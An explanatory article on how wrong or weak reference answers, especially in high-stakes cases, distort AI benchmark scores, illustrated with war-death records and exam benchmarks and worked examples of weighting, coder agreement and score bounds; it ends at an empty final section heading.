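# Evaluating AI systems when reference answers are least reliable where errors matter most

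## Reference answers and the ways they go wrong

Evaluators usually test an AI system on a fixed set of cases, such as exam questions, chest X-rays or news reports of an attack. They compare each of the system's answers with a reference answer, which is a recorded answer they take to be correct. The score is the share of answers that match. A published set of cases with its reference answers is called a benchmark.

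A system's score is only as reliable as the reference answers used to compute it. War deaths are hard to count, borderline diagnoses are hard to make, and few people can check an answer to a research-level question. In fields like these, the reference answers can be least reliable on the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. Those cases are usually few, so the overall score can look sound even when the scores on those cases are unreliable.

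### Where reference answers come from

Many references are answer keys, which the author of a question writes along with it. Keys suit multiple-choice tests and questions with one set answer, because a program can do the marking. Even experts can write flawed questions or incorrect keys. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians write and vet, and a typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve. The benchmark's own page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), reports that after an update in June 2026, 135 of the previous 350 problems had been corrected and 12 withdrawn, together 42% of the set.

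For other tasks, the reference answer is an expert's judgement of each case, such as a radiologist's label for a scan or a recruiter's rating of a CV, and a second expert might have judged differently. For questions about the world at large, evaluators often use a record that someone compiled from news stories, hospital files or court papers for another purpose.

Simple matching can't grade open-ended answers, such as an essay or a treatment plan. Evaluators instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for each level of marks, and human graders or a second language model apply it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to check the second model's grades against human judgements on a representative sample. The guide is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the European Union, Japan, the United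 Kingdom and the United States.

Because human labelling is expensive, builders tend to make new benchmarks out of old ones, and the old mistakes carry over. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced wrong labels from one benchmark into the next. Revising a benchmark may not remove every mistake either. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports further invalid questions in two mathematics benchmarks that another team had already revised, including the high-school mathematics part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

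### The truth, the reference and the system's answer

A scan shows a shadow on a patient's lung, and the radiologist writes "no tumour", which becomes the reference answer. The true answer depends only on whether the patient has a tumour, not on what anyone knows. If the system answers "tumour", the scorer marks it wrong, but a biopsy a month later may show that the radiologist was wrong.

Reference error is the difference between the reference answer and the truth. Because of it, a system's observed score, which is measured against the reference, can differ from its true score, which is what it would get if measured against the truth. Readers of an evaluation see the observed score, although they want to know the true score.

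Some apparent reference errors are really faults in how answers are compared, as when a grading program accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". *Fantastic Bugs* classes this as a grading issue. Medical answer keys can also become outdated as medicine changes. *From Small to Large* (2026), which includes an audit of answer keys for medical exam questions, separates outdated keys from wrong ones. An outdated key was right when it was written, but a system that answers by current practice still loses the mark.

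The same audit has categories for ambiguous questions and for questions where a second option is just as defensible. Such questions may have no single correct answer. A case is indeterminate if competent judges cannot assign it one answer on the available evidence. Indeterminate cases are hard to tell apart from cases that merely lack the right judge, as the checking of Humanity's Last Exam showed. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the benchmark's 2,500 very difficult questions, drawn from many disciplines, through expert review and cross-checks by several models. They passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 that had faults in the question, the worked solution or the answer, and could not settle the other 689. Some of those 689 may be indeterminate, while others need a specialist in the right subfield. The team tagged each with the expertise it would need.

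### Independent, shared and differential error

A count of wrong references says little about the damage until one knows where they fall.

Independent errors in reference answers are unrelated to the system's own mistakes. For example, misprints in a teacher's answer key don't make the questions harder, so they are no more likely to fall on questions a pupil got wrong than on those the pupil got right. If 10% of the key is misprinted and a pupil gets 20% of the questions wrong, the key and the pupil will both be wrong on about 2% of the questions, the product of the two rates. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications*, a paper on epidemiological statistics, likewise formally defines errors in two variables as independent if their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities.

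Now suppose the teacher copied the answer key from a textbook that has the wrong date for a battle, and the pupil revised from the same textbook. The pupil's wrong date matches the key, so the pupil gets the mark. This is shared error, a mistake that appears in both the system's answer and the reference answer. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* describes the general structure, in which errors in two measurements are correlated because they have a common cause.

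There is good reason to worry that language models share errors, especially when one model grades another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of models on four-option MMLU questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. The more accurate the models, the more their errors coincided, even across companies and designs. Part of that overlap may come from errors in the answer key, because two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake when the key is wrong. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred AI model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors.

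Using a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, another kind of automated judge, and found that their errors were still correlated. The study could not separate the possible causes, which include shared training, over-literal reading of the rubric and disagreement among the human raters.

Differential error varies in size or direction with the group, condition or predictor under study. A predictor is the variable whose effect on accuracy someone wants to know. If, two days after some wedding guests fell ill, an investigator asks all the guests what they ate, the healthy ones are more likely to forget the prawns because they haven't gone over the menu many times as the sick ones have. Prawns then look more dangerous than they were. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus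 on nutritional epidemiology* gives this recall bias as a typical source of differential error.

The error in a reference can be both differential and shared. If a record of war deaths is incomplete for countries with few journalists, its error is differential with respect to media coverage. If the system being tested learned about those countries from the same few news stories, the error is also shared.

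### Two records of war deaths

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, records deadly organised violence worldwide from 1989 onwards. For 2025 it registered about 76,500 deaths in one-sided violence, its term for organised attacks on civilians, according to the university news release *UCDP* (Gunnarsson, 2026). Its basic unit is the event, which *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines as a use of armed force by an organised actor that directly kills at least one person at a specific place and date. For each event, coders enter a low, a best and a high estimate of the deaths, using international news agencies, the BBC's monitoring of local news, and reports by local media, charities and international organisations. Högbladh warns that media reporting differs vastly in quality and quantity between periods and regions. When sources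 conflict and none is more reliable than the rest, UCDP takes the lower figure as its best estimate, according to Our World in Data's *How major sources collect data on conflicts and conflict deaths*.

ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) covers more kinds of event, including riots and peaceful protests, and sets no minimum number of deaths. According to the ACLED codebook, its researchers draw on sources in over 75 languages and publish every week. They enter a single death figure for each event, choosing the most conservative one where reports differ. When reports give no exact number, they follow fixed conventions listed in ACLED's *Fatalities* (2023): "dozens" becomes 12, an unspecified number of deaths becomes 3 or 10 depending on the circumstances, and a report that leaves open whether anyone died becomes 0. ACLED does not verify the reports independently, and it calls fatalities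 "the most biased and least accurate part of any conflict report". A zero in the data can therefore mean that nobody died or that nobody reported a death, and a system that answers "two" is marked wrong in both cases.

Whether a reference figure is wrong depends on the question it is meant to answer. *The Sudan War in 10 Charts*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives death-toll estimates of 150,000 to 400,000 for the war in Sudan, alongside ACLED's count of just over 58,000. ACLED says the figures differ mainly because the high estimates include people who died of hunger or lack of medical care, while its own count includes only deaths that a report ties to a particular violent incident. It describes its total as a documented minimum. An evaluator who asks a system how many people the war has killed and scores the reply against ACLED's count is using the answer to a different question.

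### Why errors can gather where the stakes are high

Reference answers can be least reliable where errors matter most, partly because the evidence is hard to get. Reporters and investigators often cannot reach the places where the fighting is worst, and a patient too frail for a biopsy may never have the test that would settle the diagnosis. People with something to gain from an answer also tend to be the ones supplying it. ACLED notes that armed groups may inflate death tolls to look strong or shrink them to avoid an international backlash. Our World in Data mentions parties that under-report to claim success and others that over-report to draw in outside help. Because such motives can bias an answer in either direction, knowing that a source has a stake in it does not tell an evaluator which way to correct it.

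High-stakes cases are often rare, so the people who label them get little practice, and a random check of the reference answers will include only a few of them.

Few people may be able to judge the answers to questions where errors matter most. The evidence is mostly about difficult questions, which are not always the ones where errors matter most, though in medicine and research the two often go together. In *From Small to Large*, on 94 of the questions that all twelve tested models missed, at least eight models agreed on the same answer, which differed from the key. The auditor's objection to the question or its key stood in 59 of these cases. But the auditor was itself a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and could have made the same mistake as the models it sided with. The study released the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

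These are reasons to expect reference answers to be least reliable where errors matter most, but an evaluator has to test this in each dataset. The audit in *Jais 3* covered 15 benchmark sets and removed 5.3% of the items overall, from 0.6% in a set on culture to 18.2% in a medical one. The medical figure fits the expectation. But the audit also found translated benchmarks particularly prone to errors, because translation can change which answer is correct, regardless of the stakes. It reviewed only items that at least one strong model had missed, so the rates don't include errors in the other items.

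In conflict data, death counts appear to be more accurate in relative terms for the largest events than for the smallest, contrary to what one might assume. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024), in *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars*, asked UCDP's own coders how far the recorded figures might be from the real ones. The coders judged that undercounting is proportionally worst in the smallest events and shrinks as the recorded toll rises.

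### Stakes weights and a worked example

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 yes-or-no cases in two strata. A stratum is a subset of cases that the evaluator treats alike in sampling or scoring. The reference answers are wrong for 2% of the 950 routine cases and 30% of the 50 high-stakes cases. That makes 19 wrong references among the routine cases and 15 among the high-stakes ones. The overall error rate is 3.4%, which most people would consider fairly low for a benchmark.

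The 3.4% treats every case as equally important. A stakes weight is a number that says how much a mistake on a case counts in the score. Give each routine case a weight of 1 and each high-stakes case a weight of 20, and the picture changes:

| Stratum | Cases | Wrong references | Weight per case | Total weight | Weight on wrong references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 19 | 1 | 950 | 19 |
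| High-stakes | 50 | 15 | 20 | 1,000 | 300 |
| All | 1,000 | 34 | | 1,950 | 319 |

The weighted share of wrong references is the weight that sits on them divided by the total weight:

$$\frac{950 \times 1 \times 0.02 + 50 \times 20 \times 0.30}{950 \times 1 + 50 \times 20} = \frac{319}{1950} \approx 16.4\%$$

The share of wrong references is 3.4% unweighted and 16.4% weighted, although the references are the same. The 50 high-stakes cases are 5% of the benchmark but carry just over half of the total weight and 94% of the weight on wrong references. The weighted share is higher because the error is differential, with the highest error rate where the weights are largest. If the error rate had been 3.4% in both strata, the weighted share would also have been 3.4%, whatever the weights.

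The weight of 20 reflects a judgement that one mistake on a high-stakes case is as bad as twenty on routine ones, and it cannot be derived from statistics. With a weight of 5 the share would be 7.8%, and with a weight of 100 it would be 25.5%. It can never exceed 30%, the error rate in the high-stakes stratum. An evaluator should therefore choose the weight based on the purpose of the test, before seeing any results. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly suggests using average accuracy to summarise typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

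The example leaves open whether the system errs on the same 34 cases as the references. Its true score may be higher or lower than the observed score, depending on whether it does.

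## Finding where a reference is weak

The worked example simply assumed that 2% of the routine references and 30% of the high-stakes ones were wrong. An evaluator with a real dataset has to estimate such rates, which takes five steps:

1. Find out how each reference answer came about.
2. Match the references against a source that other people compiled by other means.
3. Have several people label the same cases, and measure how often they disagree in each stratum.
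4. Look for single items where the pattern of systems' answers points to a wrong key.
5. Write down, for each stratum, how often the reference is wrong, by how much and in which direction.

A reference can pass every check and still be wrong, so the evaluator also needs to know how each check fails.

### How each answer came about

The evaluator needs to know who gave each answer, when, from which sources, and what rule decided it when the evidence was insufficient. For instance, a 10 in ACLED's data may be a reporter's count or ACLED's convention for an unspecified number. One row can also represent several attacks. In its methodology primer on Afghanistan, ACLED warns that reports there often refer vaguely to "militants" and combine separate events into one overview of a province or district.

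The Kosovo Memory Book is a register of people who died or disappeared in the Kosovo war. Its compilers, the Humanitarian Law Centre in Belgrade and its partner in Kosovo, store what each source reported in one layer of the database and their own conclusion in another, so anyone can go back and see where the sources conflicted. *Evaluation of the Database of the Kosovo Memory Book* (Krüger and Ball, 2014) found that unconfirmed cases had far fewer sources than confirmed ones. Confirmed victims had eight source documents on average, while 72% of the 1,603 unconfirmed cases had only one. When the compilers reviewed 36 of the unconfirmed cases, they added two people to the register. Another 17 were already on it under a different spelling or with other details, and the last 17 turned out not to be victims of the war.

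Counting sources is a quick way to sort references before checking them more closely. It can mislead, because eight newspapers may all have printed the same agency report.

In one benchmark of factual questions that Land audited, the builders had two language models label each answer and kept the label only if the models agreed. If both models make the same mistake, the label is wrong and nothing in the dataset shows it.

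### Matching against an independent source

A second source helps only if its compilers gathered their evidence differently. ACLED and UCDP both rely heavily on news reports, so an attack that no journalist heard about can be missing from both. Weidmann (2013), in *The higher the better?*, made this argument and compared ACLED's data on Afghanistan with a US military log published by WikiLeaks. Soldiers wrote the log for internal use and usually took locations from GPS receivers. The military may have had reasons to hide civilian deaths, but it had less reason to falsify the time and place of a fight.

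Weidmann kept only deadly clashes between insurgents and government or coalition troops in 2008 and 2009, which left 2,568 events from ACLED and 3,559 from the log. For each place and period, Weidmann then asked whether each source recorded at least one event. By province and month, the two sources agreed in 692 of 816 cases. The log had 74 violent province-months that ACLED lacked, and ACLED had 50 that the log lacked, so neither source was complete. The agreement fell sharply as the units became smaller:

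| Unit of comparison | Correlation between the sources |
|---|---|
| Province and month | 0.68 |
| District and week | 0.29 |
| 20-kilometre square and three days | 0.15 |

Imprecise coordinates may explain part of the mismatch in the smallest squares. Weidmann doubted that they explained it for districts, since news reports usually name the district. Evaluators should therefore match records at the level of detail of the test questions. A record that is good enough to answer "Which provinces were most violent in 2009?" may be a poor answer key for "Was there a deadly attack in this district last week?"

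Two records matched to the same event may still differ in their details. Weidmann (2015), in *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data*, linked news-based UCDP events to the military database. Vesco and colleagues report that only 53% of events overlapped in the two datasets. Weidmann wrote on the political science site Good Authority that, in the 1,077 matched pairs, only about half of the news-based locations were within 15 kilometres of the military one. Casualty figures agreed in about half of the pairs, and where they differed, the news figures were not consistently too high or too low. News-based locations were less accurate far from populated areas, and less accurate for shootings than for roadside bombs, whose sites more people can safely visit afterwards.

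That study could not measure how many attacks the news missed. For *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (2016), Weidmann started from the military's list of insurgent attacks and coded which had appeared in the international news. Vesco and colleagues report that 28.5% of the deadly attacks insurgents initiated in 2008 had appeared there. A news-based reference can thus be roughly right about the attacks it contains and still omit most of the attacks that happened.

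Military records also have gaps. Sloboda and colleagues compared the Iraq Body Count, a record of violent deaths, with sources other than journalism. According to Vesco and colleagues' summary, journalists tended to miss smaller incidents but were more likely than military sources to report those involving civilians, because military sources mainly recorded dead combatants. An evaluator who used a military log to correct a count of civilian deaths could therefore make the count less accurate.

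In Colombia, Guzmán and colleagues estimated that up to 30% of killings of trade unionists between 1999 and 2008 went unreported. An earlier comparison by Restrepo and colleagues also found UCDP's figures far too low, but largely because UCDP's definition of armed conflict excluded attacks on civilians, which it now records separately. As with the death tolls for Sudan, the figures differed partly because the sources counted different things.

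Many apparent gaps in a reference are failed matches. Krüger and Ball compared the Kosovo Memory Book with records from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and their program could not find 814 of the OSCE's records in the book. They took 200 of these at random and linked 111 by hand. Staff in Belgrade looked at 15 of the other 89 and linked 12. Matches usually failed because of misspelt names, maiden names or missing details. In another list, the compilers had swapped days and months, so a death on 12 April appeared under 4 December. An evaluator who treated every unmatched record as a missing death would have judged the book much less complete than it was.

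Matching also fails when both sources miss the same events. Suppose one list names 400 of the dead and another names 300, with 200 names on both. The longer list has caught two thirds of the names on the shorter one. If it caught two thirds of all deaths, there were 600 in total:

$$\frac{400 \times 300}{200} = 600$$

The two lists together name 500 people, so an estimated 100 deaths are on neither. This method works only if being on one list doesn't make a death more or less likely to be on the other. If another 150 people died in a valley that neither team could reach, the estimate would still be 600 although the true total was 750. Invented or duplicate names raise the estimate, because they rarely appear on both lists.

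### What keeps deaths out of the record

An evaluator who knows why deaths go unrecorded can more easily choose strata before matching. Vesco and colleagues review the research and find that several causes recur.

Politics affects what journalists can publish. Drakos and Gofas studied how the chance that a terrorist incident was reported between 1985 and 1999 related to a country's regime type and press freedom, two closely correlated factors. They concluded that autocracies largely under-report terrorism, while highly democratic countries tend to over-report it. Democracies could therefore appear to suffer more terrorism even if attacks were equally common everywhere. Regime type can also affect which perpetrators appear in the news. Baum and Zhukov studied newspaper coverage of the 2011 Libyan revolution and found that media in non-democracies ignored government atrocities and over-reported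 those by rebels, while media in democracies did the reverse.

A reference can also be weak where access is poor. Croicu and Kreutz found that UCDP's coding was less precise farther from internet access. Price and colleagues found that violence in Syria was better documented in areas that one side controlled, because human rights groups were more active there. People who died in areas the other side controlled were less likely to be counted, regardless of who killed them.

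Small events have fewer witnesses, and in *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count*, Ball and Price argue that killings with few victims are more likely to have no source at all. This is in addition to the undercounting that UCDP's coders suspected in small events that are recorded. The victim's identity also matters. In UCDP's data on Afghanistan for 2009, Otto found signs that the killing of a political figure was more likely to be reported than that of an unknown citizen.

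News coverage does not always get worse as violence increases. Urlacher compared news coverage with trends in civil war and in killings of journalists, and found no strong relationship. These causes are good reasons to split a dataset into strata, but the evaluator still has to measure the error in each stratum.

All of these conditions can change during a war. Suppose 100 people are killed in a province every month. Reporters hear of 40 of the deaths in March. A new mobile phone mast then goes up, and they hear of 60 in April. Recorded deaths rise by half, although the number of killings hasn't changed. If a test question is whether violence rose in April, a system that correctly answers "no" is marked wrong.

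According to Weidmann's summary of *A Closer Look* (2015), attacks in Afghanistan were more likely to reach the international news if they happened in areas with mobile coverage. Mobile coverage therefore seemed to increase insurgent violence in the news-based data, but the effect disappeared in the military data.

Most evaluators have no military log, so Weidmann proposed a test that needs only the news-based data. An attack that kills 20 people will probably make the news with or without a mobile network. If better reporting explains an apparent rise in violence, the rise should therefore be smaller for larger attacks. Weidmann found this pattern when he applied the test to an earlier study of mobile phones and violence in Africa. The test relies on large attacks being reported everywhere, and it could mislead if mobile phones actually encouraged small attacks more than large ones.

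### What a near-complete count makes possible

The Kosovo Memory Book names nearly all of the war's victims. Krüger and Ball evaluated a version that listed 13,517 victims from 1998 to 2000. They compared it with ten other databases, including some that its compilers had never seen, and judged it very unlikely that more than a few tens of deaths were missing.

Two statistical estimates support that conclusion. Spagat (2014), in *A Triumph of Remembering*, compared the book with a household survey that estimated 12,010 violent deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 5,500 to 18,300. The book recorded 12,965 for the same period, though the survey's interval is too wide for a strict test. A separate estimate, based on the overlap between several lists, gave 10,356 deaths for the worst three months, with an interval of 9,002 to 12,122. The book recorded 9,790 for those months. Spagat calls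 such consistency between counts of war deaths "rare and unexpected".

An evaluator with a near-complete count can measure what other records missed. In 1999, the American Bar Association listed 727 civilian victims and Human Rights Watch listed 906, while the book lists 10,305. A reference built from either 1999 list would have lacked more than nine tenths of them. A longer list is not always better. A Kosovar political party listed 11,287 civilians, but the book's compilers may have classed some of the same people as combatants or found that they had not died because of the war. Because each entry in the book has a date and a place, an evaluator can also calculate the missing share by week and municipality and check whether it is highest where errors matter most.

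Such counts are rare because they take so much work. Dozens of researchers spent more than a decade on the book, interviewing families and witnesses and going through 31,600 documents, according to the Humanitarian Law Center (2015). Researchers usually attempt this only after a war has ended, whereas evaluators often want to test systems on ongoing wars. Evaluators also can't simply apply the omission rates from Kosovo elsewhere, since few conflicts have had so much attention. And because the list of victims is online, a language model may have been trained on it, which could make its answers about Kosovo much better than its answers about wars without such a list.

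### Disagreement among the people who label

Where no second source exists, the evaluator can ask several qualified people to label the same cases without seeing each other's answers. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but this can look high when one answer is far more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

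Suppose two coders agree on 96% of routine cases and 70% of high-stakes cases. In the routine cases, each says "yes" 5% of the time, so they would agree on 90.5% by chance, and kappa is 0.58. In the high-stakes cases, each says "yes" half the time, so they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.40. If the evaluator pooled the cases and 95% of them were routine, raw agreement would be almost 95%, which would hide how often the coders disagree on high-stakes cases.

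When two coders disagree on a yes-or-no question with a definite answer, one of them is wrong. Their average error rate must therefore be at least half the rate of disagreement, which is 2% in the routine cases and 15% in the high-stakes ones.

Taking a majority vote may not help. *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* describes an attempt to replicate the labels of nine highly cited evaluation datasets. In three of them, the majority votes had zero reliability, so a new group of raters could not reproduce them. If each rater's answer is close to random, the majority's answer is too. Highly qualified raters did significantly better in a smaller pilot, which suggests hiring better raters before hiring more of them.

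High agreement between coders is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because they can share the same mistake. Two coders who read the same news report that omits deaths will both record "no deaths", and their kappa could be 1 even though both are wrong. Two radiologists who learned the same outdated rule can also agree on a wrong answer. To look for shared mistakes, the evaluator can give one coder evidence that the other has not seen.

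### Warning signs in single items

For benchmarks that many systems have taken, the systems' answers can reveal suspect keys. Item response theory is a statistical model from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Land used a version with four parameters for each item:

$$P(\text{match}) = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

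A system's ability is $\theta$, the item's difficulty is $b$, and $a$ is how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. The chance of matching the reference is close to $c$ for very weak systems and approaches $d$ as ability grows.

On a hard question with a correct key, weak systems guess and strong ones get it right, so $d$ is close to 1. If the key is wrong, strong systems tend to give the true answer and are marked wrong, so the chance of matching the key falls as ability rises. Land fitted each item twice, with $d$ fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the item if the falling curve from $d = 0$ fit the answers better.

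The audit covered 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, and flagged 874 of the items. About 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled. These percentages come from the verdicts of another language model, GPT-5.4, which read strong models' arguments for and against each answer key and could make the same mistakes as those models.

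The flags were concentrated in certain places. They fell on under 1% of the items in a set of school mathematics problems, but on 32% of a set that paired short replies with more detailed ones containing planted errors. Land found three recurring causes:

- **Mechanical labelling rules.** A reply can satisfy the rule that a benchmark's builders used without being the better reply. In one item, the preferred answer about business etiquette in Japan claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.
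- **Inherited errors.** Mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, turned up again in later benchmarks. Some had spread to many variants of the same question.
- **No single best answer.** Some items had duplicate options, or two replies of nearly equal quality. In an item that Land removed before fitting the model, someone asks how to beat their wife at checkers. Both replies refuse to help, yet the key prefers one of them.

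In the set with planted errors, whether the answer key is wrong depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure accuracy, a short, correct reply should win, even if most models prefer the longer one.

Evaluators with few systems can use a simpler method. When Land ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the reference answer, 91.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled, close to the full method's 95%. The full method also needs a varied panel of models. With 57 models, 97% of its top 100 items were mislabelled, but only 71% were with seven.

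The check can flag a correct key if weak systems guess and strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong option. Land suspected this had happened with six flagged questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But the audit treated every key in that set as correct, because checking them would have required specialists, so some of the six keys could actually be wrong. A flagged item therefore needs review before anyone changes its key.

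Shared errors are harder to catch. If every system gives the same wrong answer as the key, the item looks easy and correct. Land had to drop 1,685 items because all the generative models gave the same answer. In most of these, that answer matched the key, which could mean either that the question was easy or that the models and the key shared a mistake. Land inspected by hand the 27 source items on which every model disagreed with the key.

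Flagged items can also show that a system is suspect. One model, trained to judge the quality of replies, matched 78% of the references flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have included the labels, or it may have been tuned too closely to the benchmark, but its answers alone could not show which.

### A stratum table

Once the checks are done, the evaluator can put the results side by side. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the worked example ask whether an attack killed anyone in a given district in a given week. An aid agency will use such answers to plan its convoys, and the 50 high-stakes cases are in districts on its routes. The references come from news reports, and the evaluator has access to hospital and burial registers. With invented figures, the table might look like this:

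| | Routine cases (950) | High-stakes cases (50) |
|---|---|---|
| References with only one source | 12% | 60% |
| Cases matched with the registers | 200, chosen at random | All 50 |
| Mismatches | 9 | 22 |
| References found wrong on review | 4 (2%) | 15 (30%) |
| Recorded "no", but someone died | 2 | 13 |
| Recorded "yes", but nobody died | 2 | 2 |
| Agreement between two coders | 96% (kappa 0.58) | 70% (kappa 0.40) |
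| Items flagged from other systems' answers | 14 | 9, of which 7 were wrong |
| Possible blind spot | Deaths in neither the news nor the registers | The same, and one local hospital has closed |

A random 250 of the 1,000 cases would have included only about 12 high-stakes ones, so the evaluator checked all 50 of those and 200 of the 950 routine cases. The total number of errors in the routine cases is therefore uncertain. Four errors in 200 scale up to an estimated 19 in 950, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 48.

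The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Errors in the routine cases go both ways, but 13 of the 15 high-stakes errors are deaths the reference missed. On those 13 cases, the scoring favours systems that repeat the news. If the references were death counts instead of yes-or-no answers, the evaluator would also record the typical signed gap between the reference and the better source.

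Eight of the 15 wrong high-stakes references raised no flag. The other systems may have relied on the same news reports, so the evaluator should suspect shared error in these cases. The registers omit deaths that never reached a hospital or an official burial. If any such deaths occurred in the districts recorded as "no", the true error rate on the convoy routes would be higher than 30%.

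## What reference errors do to a single score

In the worked example, 34 cases have a wrong reference. A system is marked wrong if it answers one of these correctly and marked right if it gives the same wrong answer as the reference, so these errors can make one system look worse than it is and another look better.

### Lost marks and undeserved marks

Every case in a test falls into one row of this table:

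| System's answer | Reference answer | Observed mark | True mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, same as the reference | Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, different from the reference | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The observed and true marks differ only when the system is right and the reference is wrong (a lost mark), or when both give the same wrong answer (an undeserved mark). All other cases cancel out when the true score is subtracted from the observed one:

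$$\text{observed accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{same wrong answer}) - P(\text{system right, reference wrong})$$

Here $P$ is a share of the cases or, if the cases are weighted by stakes, a share of the total weight. The equation holds for any system and any reference, whatever caused the errors. It also means a score can be correct by luck. A system that loses 20 deserved marks and gains 20 undeserved ones still gets its true score, although 40 of its marks are wrong.

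### Independent errors lower most scores

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability $a$. The reference is wrong with probability $e$, and its errors are independent of the system's. The system matches the reference when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{observed accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = a - e(2a-1)$$

A system that is right more than half the time therefore scores too low, and the better it is, the more points it loses. A system that flips a coin still scores 50%. On questions with more than two options, the system and the reference can be wrong in different ways, so the system gets credit for a wrong answer less often.

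Independent errors also shrink the differences between systems to $1-2e$ of their true size. If 30% of the references are wrong, two systems that are truly 10 points apart will appear only 4 points apart. With 50 cases, chance moves a score by about 7 points in either direction, so a 4-point gap would be very hard to see. At the same error rate, a perfect system would score 70%, which a reader could easily mistake for mediocre performance.

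The better system still scores higher on average, as long as fewer than half of the references are wrong. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves a related result for references whose error rate depends only on the true answer. If the reference is always more likely to record the correct answer than any other single answer, a perfect system gets the highest expected score.

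A record that misses most deaths breaks that condition. Suppose half of the districts in a test had a deadly attack, and reporters missed 60% of the attacks. The reference answer is then wrongly "no" for 30% of the districts, so a perfect system scores 70%. A system that always answers "no" scores 80%, although it is right only half the time. It gets undeserved credit for every attack the reporters missed because it errs in the same direction as the reference, even though it doesn't use the news reports.

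### The worse system can rank first

Suppose two systems take the test of 1,000 cases. System A is right 90% of the time in both strata, and its errors are independent of the reference's. It should get 45 of the 50 high-stakes cases right. But 15 of the references for those 50 cases are wrong. On average, A loses 13.5 marks for correct answers to these 15 cases and gains 1.5 for wrong ones, so it scores 33 out of 50, or 66%.

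System B always gives the same answer as the reference, perhaps because it learned from the same news database. It scores 100%, and its true accuracy is exactly that of the reference:

| | A, observed | A, true | B, observed | B, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 88.4% | 90% | 100% | 98% |
| High-stakes cases | 66% | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| All cases, unweighted | 87.3% | 90% | 100% | 96.6% |
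| All cases, with stakes weights | 76.9% | 90% | 100% | 83.6% |

When cases are weighted by stakes, B appears 23 points better than A but is about 6 points worse. An aid agency that chose B because of its score would receive the answer "no" in 13 high-stakes cases in which someone had died.

If every mistake counted equally, B really would be the better system, because it makes fewer mistakes on the routine cases. A becomes better once a high-stakes case counts more than 7.6 times as much as a routine one. But the agency could not discover this by reweighting the observed scores, because B scores 100% under any weighting.

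Reference errors lowered A's score by 13 points and raised B's by 16, so an evaluator can't correct both scores just by knowing how many references are wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly finds that when language models grade answers, comparisons between models are more fragile than single scores, because assumptions about the judge's errors may hold for one model but not another.

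### How far the true score can be from the observed one

Evaluators usually don't know how often a system is right where the reference is wrong. They can still work out the worst case. Lost and undeserved marks both require a wrong reference, so neither can be more common than wrong references are:

$$|\text{observed accuracy} - \text{true accuracy}| \le P(\text{reference wrong})$$

For a weighted score, the limit is the weighted share of wrong references. System A's scores then leave these possibilities:

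| | Observed score | Wrong references | Possible true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, unweighted | 87.3% | 3.4% | 83.9% to 90.7% |
| All cases, with stakes weights | 76.9% | 16.4% | 60.6% to 93.3% |
| High-stakes cases | 66% | 30% | 36% to 96% |

The unweighted score is still informative, but we can learn very little from the high-stakes score. A matched 33 of the 50 high-stakes references. If all 15 wrong references were among those 33, A was right on only 18 cases and did worse than a coin flip. If they were all among the 17 that A did not match, A was right on 48. More cases of the same quality would not narrow this range, because it comes from errors in the references, not the sample size.

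The range also depends on the estimated error rate, so it would be wider still if the registers had missed some of the same deaths as the news. To narrow the range, the evaluator needs trusted answers for at least some cases.

Very high scores are easier to interpret. If 30% of the references are wrong, a system that scores more than 70% must have matched some of the wrong ones. B matched every reference, so its true score on the high-stakes cases must be 70%. When a system's score is higher than the references' accuracy, the evaluator should suspect that the system and the references share errors, or that the references' estimated error rate is too high.

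### How often models make the same mistake

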